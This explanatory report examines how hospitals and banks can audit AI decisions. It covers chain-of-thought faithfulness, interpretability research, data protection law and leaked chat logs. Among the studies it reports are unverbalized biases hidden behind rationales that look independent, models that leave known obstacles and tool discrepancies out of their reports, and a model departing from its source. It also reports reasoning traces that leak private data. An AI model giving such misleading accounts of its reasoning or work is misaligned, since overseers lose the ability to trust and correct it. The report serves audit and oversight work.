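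Arcuschin and colleagues tested their method by instructing a model to apply 40 biases secretly and 40 openly. The method detected 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. They also compared QwQ-32B with a related model that had no special training in reasoning, and found the same number of unverbalized biases in both. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that reasoning models are more faithful. Perhaps reasoning models are better at reporting an explicit hint than an influence spread across thousands of decisions.

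### What the reasoning of newer models contains

The models in the medical and loan studies are more than a year old, and newer ones do not clearly do better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less informative than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI measured this by having another model read Astra's chain of thought and answer questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer.

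Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, which often omitted the evidence the reader needed. Sometimes it wrote almost nothing. When the two models' chains of thought were the same length, the difference between the models largely disappeared in several of the tests.

It remained in a test of health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This repeats the result of the medical hint test in a much more capable model, with the full chain of thought available. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A doctor might learn more about this influence from the answer than from the chain of thought.

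Later models may also leave things out of their reports. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's review of OpenAI's next system card, quotes a finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when describing their work. If an agent couldn't open part of a patient's chart and didn't report it, that omission could matter more to the doctor than anything in its chain of thought.

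### When incomplete reasoning is still useful

Stored reasoning still has value, because it can leave out one influence on an answer and reveal many others. In OpenAI's tests, a reader who could see the chain of thought did substantially better than one who saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought generally helped.

Written reasoning is most informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without it. If a model adds up 30 debts from a bank statement and writes each subtotal, an auditor can find any debt it counted twice. The auditor can also check the arithmetic against the statement, so the record is useful even if the model did some of the work differently from what it wrote.

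The chain of thought is also more informative when it contains something unwelcome. If the model wrote that the woman's surname suggested she was foreign, the bank would have good reason to investigate, even if the model then called this irrelevant. The bank would learn much less from the absence of such a remark. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, seldom cited religion even when its decision had changed with the applicant's religion.

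Suppose the chain of thought in the missing blood test case includes "repeat blood test in six weeks" but the draft note does not. The investigator can then rule out a speech recognition failure, because the instruction reached the model. If the chain of thought doesn't mention the test, the instruction may have been missing from the transcript, or the model may have overlooked it. The investigator needs the transcript to tell which.

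To judge a model's written reasoning, a reader also needs the model's instructions. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) classified the reasoning of models that were told to follow a source document faithfully but faced what it calls "opposing sources". In 65.1% of cases, a Claude Sonnet model argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning that it was departing from the content. Claude's reasoning looks responsible to a reader who doesn't know that the model was told to stick to the source.

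These tests used contested material, and a visit note contains less that a model would object to. But the same thing could happen on a smaller scale. A model might reason that a patient's account of a drug's side effects is medically implausible and leave it out, even though the hospital had asked for a record of what the patient reported. Someone who read only the reasoning might approve of the omission.

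A bank can treat each stated reason as a hypothesis and test the important ones by changing the input. The stored text is a starting point, but the bank should also test facts that the text doesn't mention.

### What a hospital or bank can store

Many customers never receive the full chain of thought. By late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were giving customers of their newer reasoning models a summary instead. They could also return an encrypted block that the customer can store but not read. The customer's software sends the block back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, returned the full text, and anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can store everything it writes.

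Information can also be lost when the reasoning is summarized. Suppose the loan model writes, "Debts are 52% of income. The policy limit is 50%, so this is close. History is only 14 months. The address is in a poor area. Refuse." A summary might read, "Reviewed the applicant's debts and credit history and found them insufficient." That would be true, but it would omit the address, the figures and the fact that the decision was close. The bank can't check what was left out unless it has the original.

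When AISI evaluated GPT-6 Astra through the interface that customers use, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. A hospital might lose fewer because its requests are usually shorter, but it should count the log entries that have reasoning tokens and no summary before it relies on the summaries.

This also limits how far OpenAI's encouraging results apply to its customers. Its tests gave the reader the original chain of thought, but a bank that uses OpenAI's service has at most the summary. If an investigation needs the original text, the bank will have to ask the provider for it, so it should find out in advance whether and for how long the provider keeps it.

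To get reasons they can store in full, some deployers ask the model to include them in its answer, as Afolabi and colleagues did. But if the model has already reasoned in hidden text, the reasons in the answer are a second account, which it may have written after settling on a conclusion.

### Asking for reasons can change the answer

Asking for written reasoning can also make the answer worse. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks with real clinical text in nine languages. The tasks included identifying diagnoses, extracting drug details and summarising records. The researchers ran each task two ways, asking for the answer alone or for step-by-step reasoning followed by the answer.

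Scores fell for 82 of the 95 models when they had to write out their reasoning. The strongest models lost less than the weaker ones, with small drops of 1.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.1 for DeepSeek-R1 and 3.5 for GPT-4o. Of the 13 models that improved, ten gained less than a point. The researchers repeated the comparison on four models with different wordings of the request, and the scores fell each time.

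This is surprising, because written steps help models with mathematics. A likely explanation is that many clinical tasks depend on finding and copying the right detail from a messy record, and each extra sentence is another chance for a mistake. Consistent with this, the loss was greater when the reasoning was longer, even when measured against direct answers to the same questions, and smaller when the reasoning stayed close to the medical terms in the record. Reasoning that led to wrong answers also contained more numbers, units and abbreviations that were absent from the record.

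The study may overstate how much step-by-step reasoning lowers current systems' scores. Stronger models lost less, and today's models are stronger than any of the 95 tested. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before it answers by default, so for that model the study probably compared some reasoning with more reasoning. The study scored summaries and free-text answers by their word overlap with a reference answer, which can penalise good answers that use different words.

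A hospital that switches on written reasoning to improve its records may get different notes, and some of them may be worse. Wu and colleagues provide a simple test, in which the hospital runs the same records with and without the request for reasoning and compares the results. The hospital could also ask for reasons only after the model has written the note. This would leave the note unchanged, but the reasons could not have helped produce it.

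## What happens inside the model that no log shows?

A language model computes millions of numbers, called activations, to produce a single token, and ordinary logs contain none of them. Researchers can now read some of these numbers, and have found influences on models' answers, and methods of reaching them, that the models' written reasons leave out. But the tools for reading activations explain only some answers, and those only partly. They can suggest what an investigator should test, but seldom establish why a model refused a loan or left a blood test out of a note.

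### Layers of numbers, and the space they take up

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens. If a doctor mentions a blood test and then says "repeat it in six weeks", attention can add information about the blood test to the list for "it". A second step processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model converts the newest token's list into a probability for every possible next token.

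Llama 3.3 70B, a large model with downloadable weights, has 80 layers and lists of 8,192 numbers. At two bytes per number, keeping one list per layer for one token takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes. A case of 10,000 tokens would take about 13 gigabytes. The tired patient's visit note, with 6,950 tokens of prompt and draft, would take 9 gigabytes, although its text fits into 28 kilobytes. For 2.5 million such visits a year, a health system would need about 23 million gigabytes for activations, compared with 70 for text. Even this leaves out the numbers that the model computes within each layer.

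Anyone who has kept the weights, the tokens and the software can recompute activations later, so there is little reason to store them. The investigator feeds in the draft that the model already wrote, so the random choice of tokens that makes a draft hard to reproduce doesn't matter. One pass gives the activations for every token, apart from small rounding differences.

The hospital needs to have saved the exact tokens, including any hidden reasoning, because software can split the same text into tokens in more than one way. A customer of a hosted model doesn't have the weights and often lacks the full reasoning, so only the provider could do this.

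### A mortgage model that treated names alike

Activations have no labels, but researchers can compare them for two inputs that differ in a known way. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) did this with mortgage applications that differed in the applicant's race. Their paper is a preliminary draft and, although both work at the Bank of England, does not represent the Bank's views.

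The researchers invented 1,500 pairs of loan applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with downloadable weights, had to approve or deny each application. It approved 409 with White names and 407 with Black names. Its decisions differed within 22 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10, a gap that chance easily explains.

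The researchers then looked at the activations at the last token of each application, where the model makes its decision. For each pair, they subtracted the White-name activations from the Black-name activations, then averaged the results to get one difference, μ, for each of the 48 layers. The length of μ grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last.

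Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying information about race, and the drop as a final safeguard. Both readings are open to doubt. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both at layer 24, where it started to grow, and at layer 46, so the activations as a whole must have grown too. Models of this kind also rescale their activations after the last layer, which could account for much of the drop.

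To find out whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added it back while the model was running, a technique called steering:

h′ = h + *d* × α × μ

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and h′ is the list the model continues with after the push. The direction *d* is +1 for a push towards Black names and −1 for a push towards White names, and α is the strength, up to 40. Suppose h had only two numbers, (10, 4), and μ was (0.1, −0.05), about 1% of the size of h. A push of strength 40 towards Black names would add (4, −2), and the model would continue from (14, 2).

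They tried this on 100 of the pairs:

| Original decision | Push | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 32 approvals with White names | Towards Black names | At strength 40 in layers 18 to 24, almost all became refusals |
| 31 approvals with Black names | Towards White names | Little |
| 68 refusals with White names | Towards Black names | Little |
| 69 refusals with Black names | Towards White names | Little |

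Pushing the Black-name approvals just as hard in the opposite direction had little effect, so the refusals in the first row probably didn't come just from disturbing the model. The researchers also steered with differences between names from the same racial group, which reversed far fewer decisions. But these differences were much smaller, so the same strength gave a weaker push.

They could not trace the effect to anything more specific. They tried using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express activations as a mixture of *features*. Only a few features are active at once, and each ideally corresponds to a concept a person can name. At the four layers they examined, the features that differed most between Black and White names had no recognisable connection with race. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders, with about 16,000 features each, may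 have been too small to isolate it.

### Can change a decision, or did change one?

The steering experiment shows that the model held information linked to race, and that amplifying this information many times could turn approvals into refusals. It doesn't show that race affected decisions in normal use. The weakest push the researchers tried was five times μ, while changing the name is roughly equivalent to adding μ once. The 1,500 pairs tested the name change directly, and approvals hardly differed.

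They also took the difference from layer 46 and added it at layer 24, where it turned all 32 approvals into refusals at a strength of only 10. They take this as evidence that the later signal is especially relevant to the decision. But the later difference is also longer, so adding ten times that difference may be as large a change as adding forty times the earlier one.

The pattern differed between models. Qwen2.5 14B also treated the names alike, but steering it affected applications with Black names most, the reverse of Gemma. Steering Llama 3.1 8B produced no reliable reversals, because at the layers where steering had any effect, it made the model incoherent. These differences make it harder to interpret the signal as a general learned prejudice against Black applicants.

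Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditors should examine a model's internals as well as its decisions. That seems a sensible precaution, since a later version of the model might not suppress the signal. However, rerunning the application under other names gives better evidence when investigating a single refusal. In the 22 pairs with different decisions, changing the name changed the decision, even though the averages were almost equal.

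### A feature for race in hospital notes

In a study of clinical notes, race affected the model's answers, but removing the features for race hardly changed those answers. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, searched two small Gemma 2 models for features that predicted a patient's race from a discharge summary. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. In the smaller model, the most predictive feature was active on "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

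The researchers then gave the models accounts of 500 hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Amplifying the feature raised the share of "yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Amplifying a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one. None of the models' written reasoning mentioned race. In one example, the answer changed from no to yes, and the explanation cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

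As in the mortgage study, this effect appeared only when someone amplified the signal, so Ahsan and Wallace also tried more realistic tasks, such as finding evidence of a condition in a patient's notes or deciding whether to give pain medication. Writing a race into otherwise identical cases shifted the models' preference between yes and no in all five tests, though not always against Black patients. Telling the model not to make assumptions based on race reduced the gap in four of the five tests, but switching off seven to nine race features changed the preference by less than 3%. An investigator who found the known race features inactive therefore couldn't conclude that race had no influence.

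Feature labels can also mislead. A public database described one feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it was active on heart valve replacements. The researchers had to write new descriptions based on clinical text.

Other clinical work is less detailed. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) maps roughly where five models process symptoms, diseases, drugs and patients' ages. In Llama 3.3 70B, most of this processing happens in the first half of the layers. Such a map could help researchers choose which layers to examine, but it can't explain why a model gave a particular answer about one patient.

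### Tracing a sum and a diagnosis

Circuit tracing follows the influence of one feature on another through the layers, from the prompt to a word in the answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in four steps:

1. Train a more readable substitute for part of the model, in this case one with 30 million features.
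2. Run it on one prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to one chosen token of the answer.
3. Remove the weak contributions and group related features by hand. The result is a diagram called an attribution graph.
4. Suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the formula for the second step. Feature *s* contributes *a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ to a later feature *t*, where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w*ₛₜ is how strongly *s* affects *t*.

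For example, Haiku correctly completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph showed features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The researchers also traced how Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another worked out that it ended in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach addition that way, but the trace showed a different method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them by a separate process.

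In a medical example, the written reason and the trace agreed. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom to check for. Haiku answered "visual disturbances" and gave pre-eclampsia as its reason. The graph contained features for pre-eclampsia, although the prompt never used the word. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by her blood pressure. Weaker features represented gallbladder and bile duct disorders. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of those disorders.

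Another medical trace involved a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing the two.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They published cases where the method worked, and they warn of a "very significant likelihood" that it would miss computation important for safety.

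The method also takes the model's attention as given, so a graph doesn't explain why the model drew on one part of the transcript and not another. And a graph starts from a token the model wrote, but the draft visit note has no token for the missing blood test. An investigator would have to guess where the instruction should have been, then trace the words that appeared there.

### Automatic labels and readable activations

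Labelling and grouping features by hand is slow, and language models can now do some of the work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a model short descriptions of the features and asked it to group them. On questions like the one about Dallas, the model found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. These questions are much simpler than a loan file, and the researchers knew in advance what the intermediate step should be.

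A more direct approach turns activations into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first describes a list of activations in words, and the second reconstructs the list from the description alone. A description scores well if the reconstruction is close to the original. The trained systems recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

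The method helped explain a mismatch like one an auditor might find in a log. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. A complete log would show both numbers but not where 491 came from. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for "ends with 91" were already active while the model was reading the problem.

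Investigators can't assume these descriptions are accurate. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such false claims were common and did not become rarer with training. The descriptions were more reliable about broad themes than about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were also more reliable. A reader can check claims about the text by reading it, but can't check claims about the model's reasons that way.

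Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated auditor had to discover a motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens to write. At 300 each, describing every token of the visit note at a single layer would take about two million tokens.

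A result from October 2026 may make the model's own parts easier to read. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive and negative sides of a neuron's output) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Researchers had generally believed that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they built substitutes with features. thezvi's *I Can See Everything* calls the work an important advance but rejects the idea that it will soon solve the problem of reading models. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* also considers a solution very far off. Even with a correct label for every neuron, an investigator would have to work out how thousands of them combined to produce one refusal.

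### What an investigator could do today

Published uses of interpretability tools on credit and clinical models are research experiments, and no bank or hospital seems to have reported using the tools to explain a disputed decision. A bank that runs its own language model could start with the simplest tool, a linear probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers average a model's activations over many texts about a concept to find a direction for it, then measure how closely new activations match that direction. If a probe for the applicant's neighbourhood responded strongly as the model reached its decision, that would show only that the information was present, so the bank would have reason to rerun the file with a different address to test whether it affected the decision.

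In the case of the missing blood test, an investigator could build a probe for follow-up instructions and apply it to the doctor's remark in the transcript and to the end of the draft. If the probe responded only to the remark, that would suggest the model had registered the instruction but its influence had faded by the time the model wrote the ending. A missing response would be weaker evidence than a response, because a probe can fail on wording unlike the texts used to build it.

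According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the features of one model reported different results. In a dispute, the bank's expert and the applicant's expert might therefore present different graphs of how the model reached the same refusal, and a court would need experiments on the original model to choose between them.

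## How can a full record be kept without exposing patients and customers?

A hospital or bank can reduce the risk of keeping a full record, though not eliminate it, by limiting who can read the text and how long it is kept. The text an investigator most needs is usually also the most sensitive. The transcript that would show whether the doctor mentioned the repeat blood test also contains everything else the patient said, perhaps about his drinking or his marriage. The chart passages in the prompt contain past diagnoses, and a chain of thought may contain unchecked guesses about him.

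The conflict is milder for the loan, because the lender has to keep most of the scoring model's inputs anyway.

### What data protection law allows

The GDPR lets an organisation collect personal data only for stated purposes (purpose limitation) and only as much as those purposes need (data minimisation). The organisation may keep data that identifies people only for as long as the purposes require (storage limitation). People can also ask it to erase their data. But the organisation must also be able to show that it follows these principles, which is difficult without records.

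A hospital needs a specific purpose for keeping recordings of visits, such as "to investigate errors in AI-drafted notes." "In case it is useful" is too vague. The purpose also limits what else the hospital can do with its records. The log shows that the doctor signed the note after 52 seconds, but a hospital that kept the log to investigate errors couldn't simply reuse it to rank doctors by speed.

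If EU or national law requires an organisation to keep a record, it can refuse a request to erase it, but only for what the law covers and for as long as the law requires. German law, for example, requires doctors to keep patient records for ten years after treatment ends, so a patient there can't have a signed visit note erased before then. The law doesn't mention the audio, the prompt or the unedited draft, so a hospital can't easily use it to justify keeping those. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is similarly hard to use as a justification for keeping the text, because the Act doesn't require most systems to log it. Foreign law doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR, so an American rule such as Regulation B would not justify keeping a record on this basis.

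If no law requires the record, the organisation needs another legal ground. A private bank would usually claim a legitimate interest, which it must weigh against the applicant's interests and rights. A public hospital would more likely rely on its public task. Health data needs a further justification, such as providing care or defending a legal claim. Under either ground, people can object, and the organisation must then stop using their data unless it has compelling reasons or needs the data for legal claims.

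The exception for legal claims is useful once there is a dispute, but it may not allow a hospital to keep millions of recordings because a few patients might sue. A fixed retention period based on how long errors take to surface is easier to defend than indefinite storage.

Erasure can also harm the person who asks for it. If the man with the abnormal blood test had his recording deleted a week after the visit, he would lose his best evidence that the doctor told him to repeat the test. If he realises before the deletion that he needs the recording for a legal claim, the GDPR lets him ask the hospital to keep it but do little else with it, even if the hospital no longer needs it.

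American patients have no general right to have their medical records erased, but HIPAA requires hospitals to limit many uses and disclosures of patient data to the minimum necessary. This requirement doesn't apply to disclosures for treatment.

### Exposed chat logs

Companies have left AI chat logs open to strangers. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* describes how a researcher gained access to 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI because the company had misconfigured its database. The files contained users' complete chat histories, including questions about suicide, with times and the model each user had chosen. This is close to what an auditor would want.

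Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) explains that the app is a "wrapper", which passes users' messages to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The leak exposed the app's own copy of those messages. A bank's contract with OpenAI would therefore not protect an applicant if a loan officer pasted her file into such an app. The bank would have no record of the prompt, and the app's owner might not protect its copy.

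An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Apps on Apple App Store Leak Data of Millions of Users* (2026) reports that security researchers found leaks in 196 of 198 iPhone apps, most of which used AI. Its totals for Chat & Ask AI differ, with more records but fewer users, so the exact size of that exposure is uncertain.

Keeping logs for only a few days doesn't prevent their exposure. Malwarebytes' *When AI chatbots leak and how it happens* (2025) reports that Vyro AI, an app company, left a log server open to anyone who found it. The server held only about two to seven days of logs, but these came to 116 gigabytes. Because new entries kept arriving, someone who copied the logs every two days could have built a continuous record.

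These were consumer apps, so they are poor evidence of how often hospital or bank systems leak, but better evidence of what can happen when staff use such apps without permission.

Staff who use public AI tools may also create evidence against their employer. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* describes a February 2026 ruling that documents a criminal defendant had made with a public AI tool were not privileged, even though he later shared them with his lawyer. The judge took into account that the tool's privacy policy allowed the company to collect and use what the defendant typed. If the doctor learned of the missed test and used a public chatbot to draft an account of the visit, the patient's lawyers might be able to obtain that conversation on similar reasoning.

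### The court orders against OpenAI

A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete chats. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other news organisations followed. The plaintiffs wanted chat logs to show how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to delete.

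According to OpenAI, the order covered its Free, Plus, Pro and Team subscriptions, as well as customers who used its models through their own software without a zero-retention agreement. It did not cover Enterprise or Edu customers, or requests made under a zero-retention agreement. Patient details that a small clinic entered through a Team subscription would therefore have been preserved, while those a hospital entered under an Enterprise contract would not. A clinic that bought note-drafting software from another company would have had to ask that company whether it had a zero-retention agreement. The duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025.

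The news organisations also wanted to read the logs. They asked for 120 million conversations and settled for OpenAI's offer of 20 million, according to *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026). OpenAI then proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved their articles. Judge Wang refused because the other chats could also show whether ChatGPT competed with the newspapers. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but decided that they were protected enough by the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs. Two months later Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

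If a loan officer had used an ordinary ChatGPT account, lawyers in an unrelated dispute could therefore read details from a loan applicant's file. Removing the applicant's name would help, but someone who knew her might still identify her from her employer, debts and town.

### What explanations give away

An explanation can reveal facts about the model or about other people. Take the simple loan formula, in which the score depends only on the percentage of income that goes on debt. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that she scored 634 with debts at 52% and would have scored 640 with debts at 50%. She can now calculate that each percentage point costs

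(640 − 634) / (52 − 50) = 3 points.

Suppose the letter also includes a feature attribution that compares her with one real customer whom the bank accepted and gives her debts a value of −48. She can divide 48 by 3 to work out that the customer's debts were 16 percentage points lower than hers, at 36% of income. The bank has then disclosed a fact from that customer's file, even without naming them. It can avoid this by comparing applicants with an invented person or with the average of a large group.

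A model with hundreds of inputs is harder to reverse-engineer, but a competitor or fraudster could submit many invented applications and study the replies. Counterfactual explanations would especially help them because each one identifies a point near the border between refusal and acceptance. A reason code such as "excessive obligations in relation to income" reveals much less.

Explanations can sometimes reveal whose data trained a model. Models often fit the records they were trained on more closely than new ones, and this difference can show up in an attribution. Someone who already has a person's record may then be able to guess whether it was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with HIV, correctly guessing that a person's record was included would reveal their diagnosis.

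### Private details in the chain of thought

A chain of thought often repeats private facts that the answer leaves out. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri et al., 2025) tested models with invented profiles of 20 people, each with 26 facts such as age and health conditions. The model had to decide whether to share a given fact during a task such as booking a restaurant. It was told to write placeholders in its reasoning instead of the facts.

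The eight reasoning models mostly did not follow this instruction. Between 19% and 78% of their chains of thought contained at least one private fact, and even the model that complied most often used placeholders in only about 5%. Most of the 100 leaks examined in the reasoning were simple recall. For example, when asked whether to share someone's age, a model would begin by writing down the age.

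When researchers made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the share of answers with a leak fell by about 10 percentage points, but the share of chains of thought containing private facts rose by about 12 points. A hospital that tested only the answers would have seen the improvement and missed the increased exposure in the chains of thought.

Later tests also found leaks that appear only in the reasoning:

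| Test | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) | In 11% of 4,000 cases, a sensitive conclusion appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer |
| *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) | Depending on the model, 3% to 49% of complete replies leaked protected facts only in the reasoning |

In the second of these tests, telling models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated details from German, French or Italian records, so a tool that searched the log for the original wording would miss the translated details.

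In *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) put personal details into prompts and told six models not to repeat them. On average, the models leaked the details in 52.3% of tests when asked for them directly, and in 86.3% when also told to reason step by step. For social security numbers, the rate rose from 0% to 51% for Claude Opus and from 4% to 100% for Llama 3.3. These prompts were designed to extract the details, so the rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary requests cause leaks.

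If the hospital already stores a prompt that includes the patient's age, a chain of thought that repeats it adds little risk, provided the same access controls protect both. The risk is greater when the copies are in different places. *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts* (2026) points out that chains of thought commonly end up in developer dashboards and analytics systems, where people who have no access to the patient's chart may read them. The reasoning can also contain new claims, such as a guess that the patient drinks too much, which is personal data even if it is wrong.

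### Seven ways to limit exposure

Each common remedy protects against different people and costs an auditor something different.

| Remedy | What it protects | What an auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Details that the software recognises as private | Any evidence removed by mistake |
| Pseudonyms | Identity, from readers without the list that links codes to names | Little, if the auditor can use the list |
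| Hashes without text | The wording, unless someone can guess it | The contents |
| A separate encryption key for each person | Text about people whose keys the hospital has deleted | That text, permanently |
| A separate store with access control | Text, from staff with no reason to read it | Time spent getting permission |
| Short retention | Text older than the limit | Evidence of harm that surfaces later |
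| Zero retention by the provider | Text, from leaks and court orders at the provider | The provider's copy |

Pseudonyms and separate storage destroy the least evidence, so they are a sensible starting point. A hospital could replace the patient's name with a code and keep the transcript in a separate store that opens only with two people's approval. But the transcript might still mention the patient's job or a rare illness, and anyone who obtains the list matching codes to names can identify the patient. The GDPR therefore still applies to the hospital's copy. Neither measure stops a court from ordering disclosure.

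Redaction can miss private details that are worded unexpectedly, and it can remove details that an investigator needs. OpenAI's first version of the 20 million logs, from December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, or roughly a thousand per conversation. In a brief asking the court to penalise OpenAI, the News Plaintiffs (2026) quote Judge Wang as calling the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. According to the brief, this version still hid some of the newspapers' names and web domains, which made it harder to search for their articles.

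The brief, which is one side's account, also alleges that OpenAI kept deleting logs after the preservation order. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI faces sanctions bid*, 2026) and argued in court in August that it had not violated the order (Moreno, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, 2026).

The same mistake could undermine a much smaller investigation. If the doctor had said "repeat the test on 23 November", software that removes dates would leave "repeat the test on [date]". An investigator could still tell that the instruction reached the transcript, but not whether the note gave the right date. Software that removed the whole sentence would make it look as if the doctor had never mentioned the test.

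Redacting the stored copy doesn't change the model's answer. Green and colleagues instead replaced private facts in the reasoning before the models wrote their answers. Privacy improved by about 3 percentage points on average, but the models became about 8 points worse at sharing the facts the task required. A hospital can avoid that loss by redacting after the model has answered, but it still has to decide whether to keep the unredacted original for investigators.

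### Why a plain hash does not hide a social security number

A hash function can't be run backwards, so replacing a social security number with its hash may look safe. But the number has only nine digits, so there are at most 10⁹ possibilities, and slightly fewer in practice because some numbers are never valid. An attacker can hash every one and look for a match. At ten million hashes a second, this takes

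10⁹ / 10⁷ = 100 seconds.

A graphics card can do it much faster. The attacker can also save the results and use them to reverse all the other numbers in the log.

Adding a different random value, called a salt, to each number before hashing prevents the attacker from reusing saved results. But software normally stores the salt beside the hash, so the attacker can repeat the search for each person, taking another 100 seconds each time.

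A keyed hash works better because it mixes a secret key into the calculation:

code = H(key, number)

An attacker who doesn't know the key can't check a guess, and a key of 256 random bits has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to try. The same social security number still produces the same code each time, so an auditor can find all the entries about one applicant without seeing her number. If the key leaks, however, the attacker can again test every social security number in 100 seconds. The bank should therefore store the key separately from the log and restrict who can use it.

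Other short fields are even easier to guess. A debt ratio recorded as a whole percentage has about a hundred likely values, and a field for "HIV positive" has two. A visit note of 538 tokens is far too long to guess in full, unless it is mostly standard phrases from a template.

### Deleting a key instead of a record

Encryption with a separate key for each person can reconcile erasure with a log that nobody is supposed to change. It works in four steps:

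1. The hospital creates a random key for the patient and stores it apart from the log.
2. Software encrypts his transcripts, prompts and drafts with that key before writing them to the log.
3. The software computes the log's hash chain from the encrypted text.
4. When the hospital has to erase his data, it destroys the key.

After the hospital destroys the key, the encrypted text remains in the log and in every backup, but nobody can read it. The hash chain still passes its check because the stored text hasn't changed. An auditor can see that the hospital logged a visit and, if the hospital recorded that step, that it destroyed the key. The auditor can't recover what anyone said.

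Erasing data by destroying its encryption key works only if the hospital destroys every copy of the key, and it doesn't affect unencrypted copies in emails or dashboards. It is also awkward when one entry concerns several people, as when an agent searches 40 charts at once. Whether destroying a key counts as erasure under the GDPR isn't settled, since the encrypted text still exists.

### Zero retention by the provider

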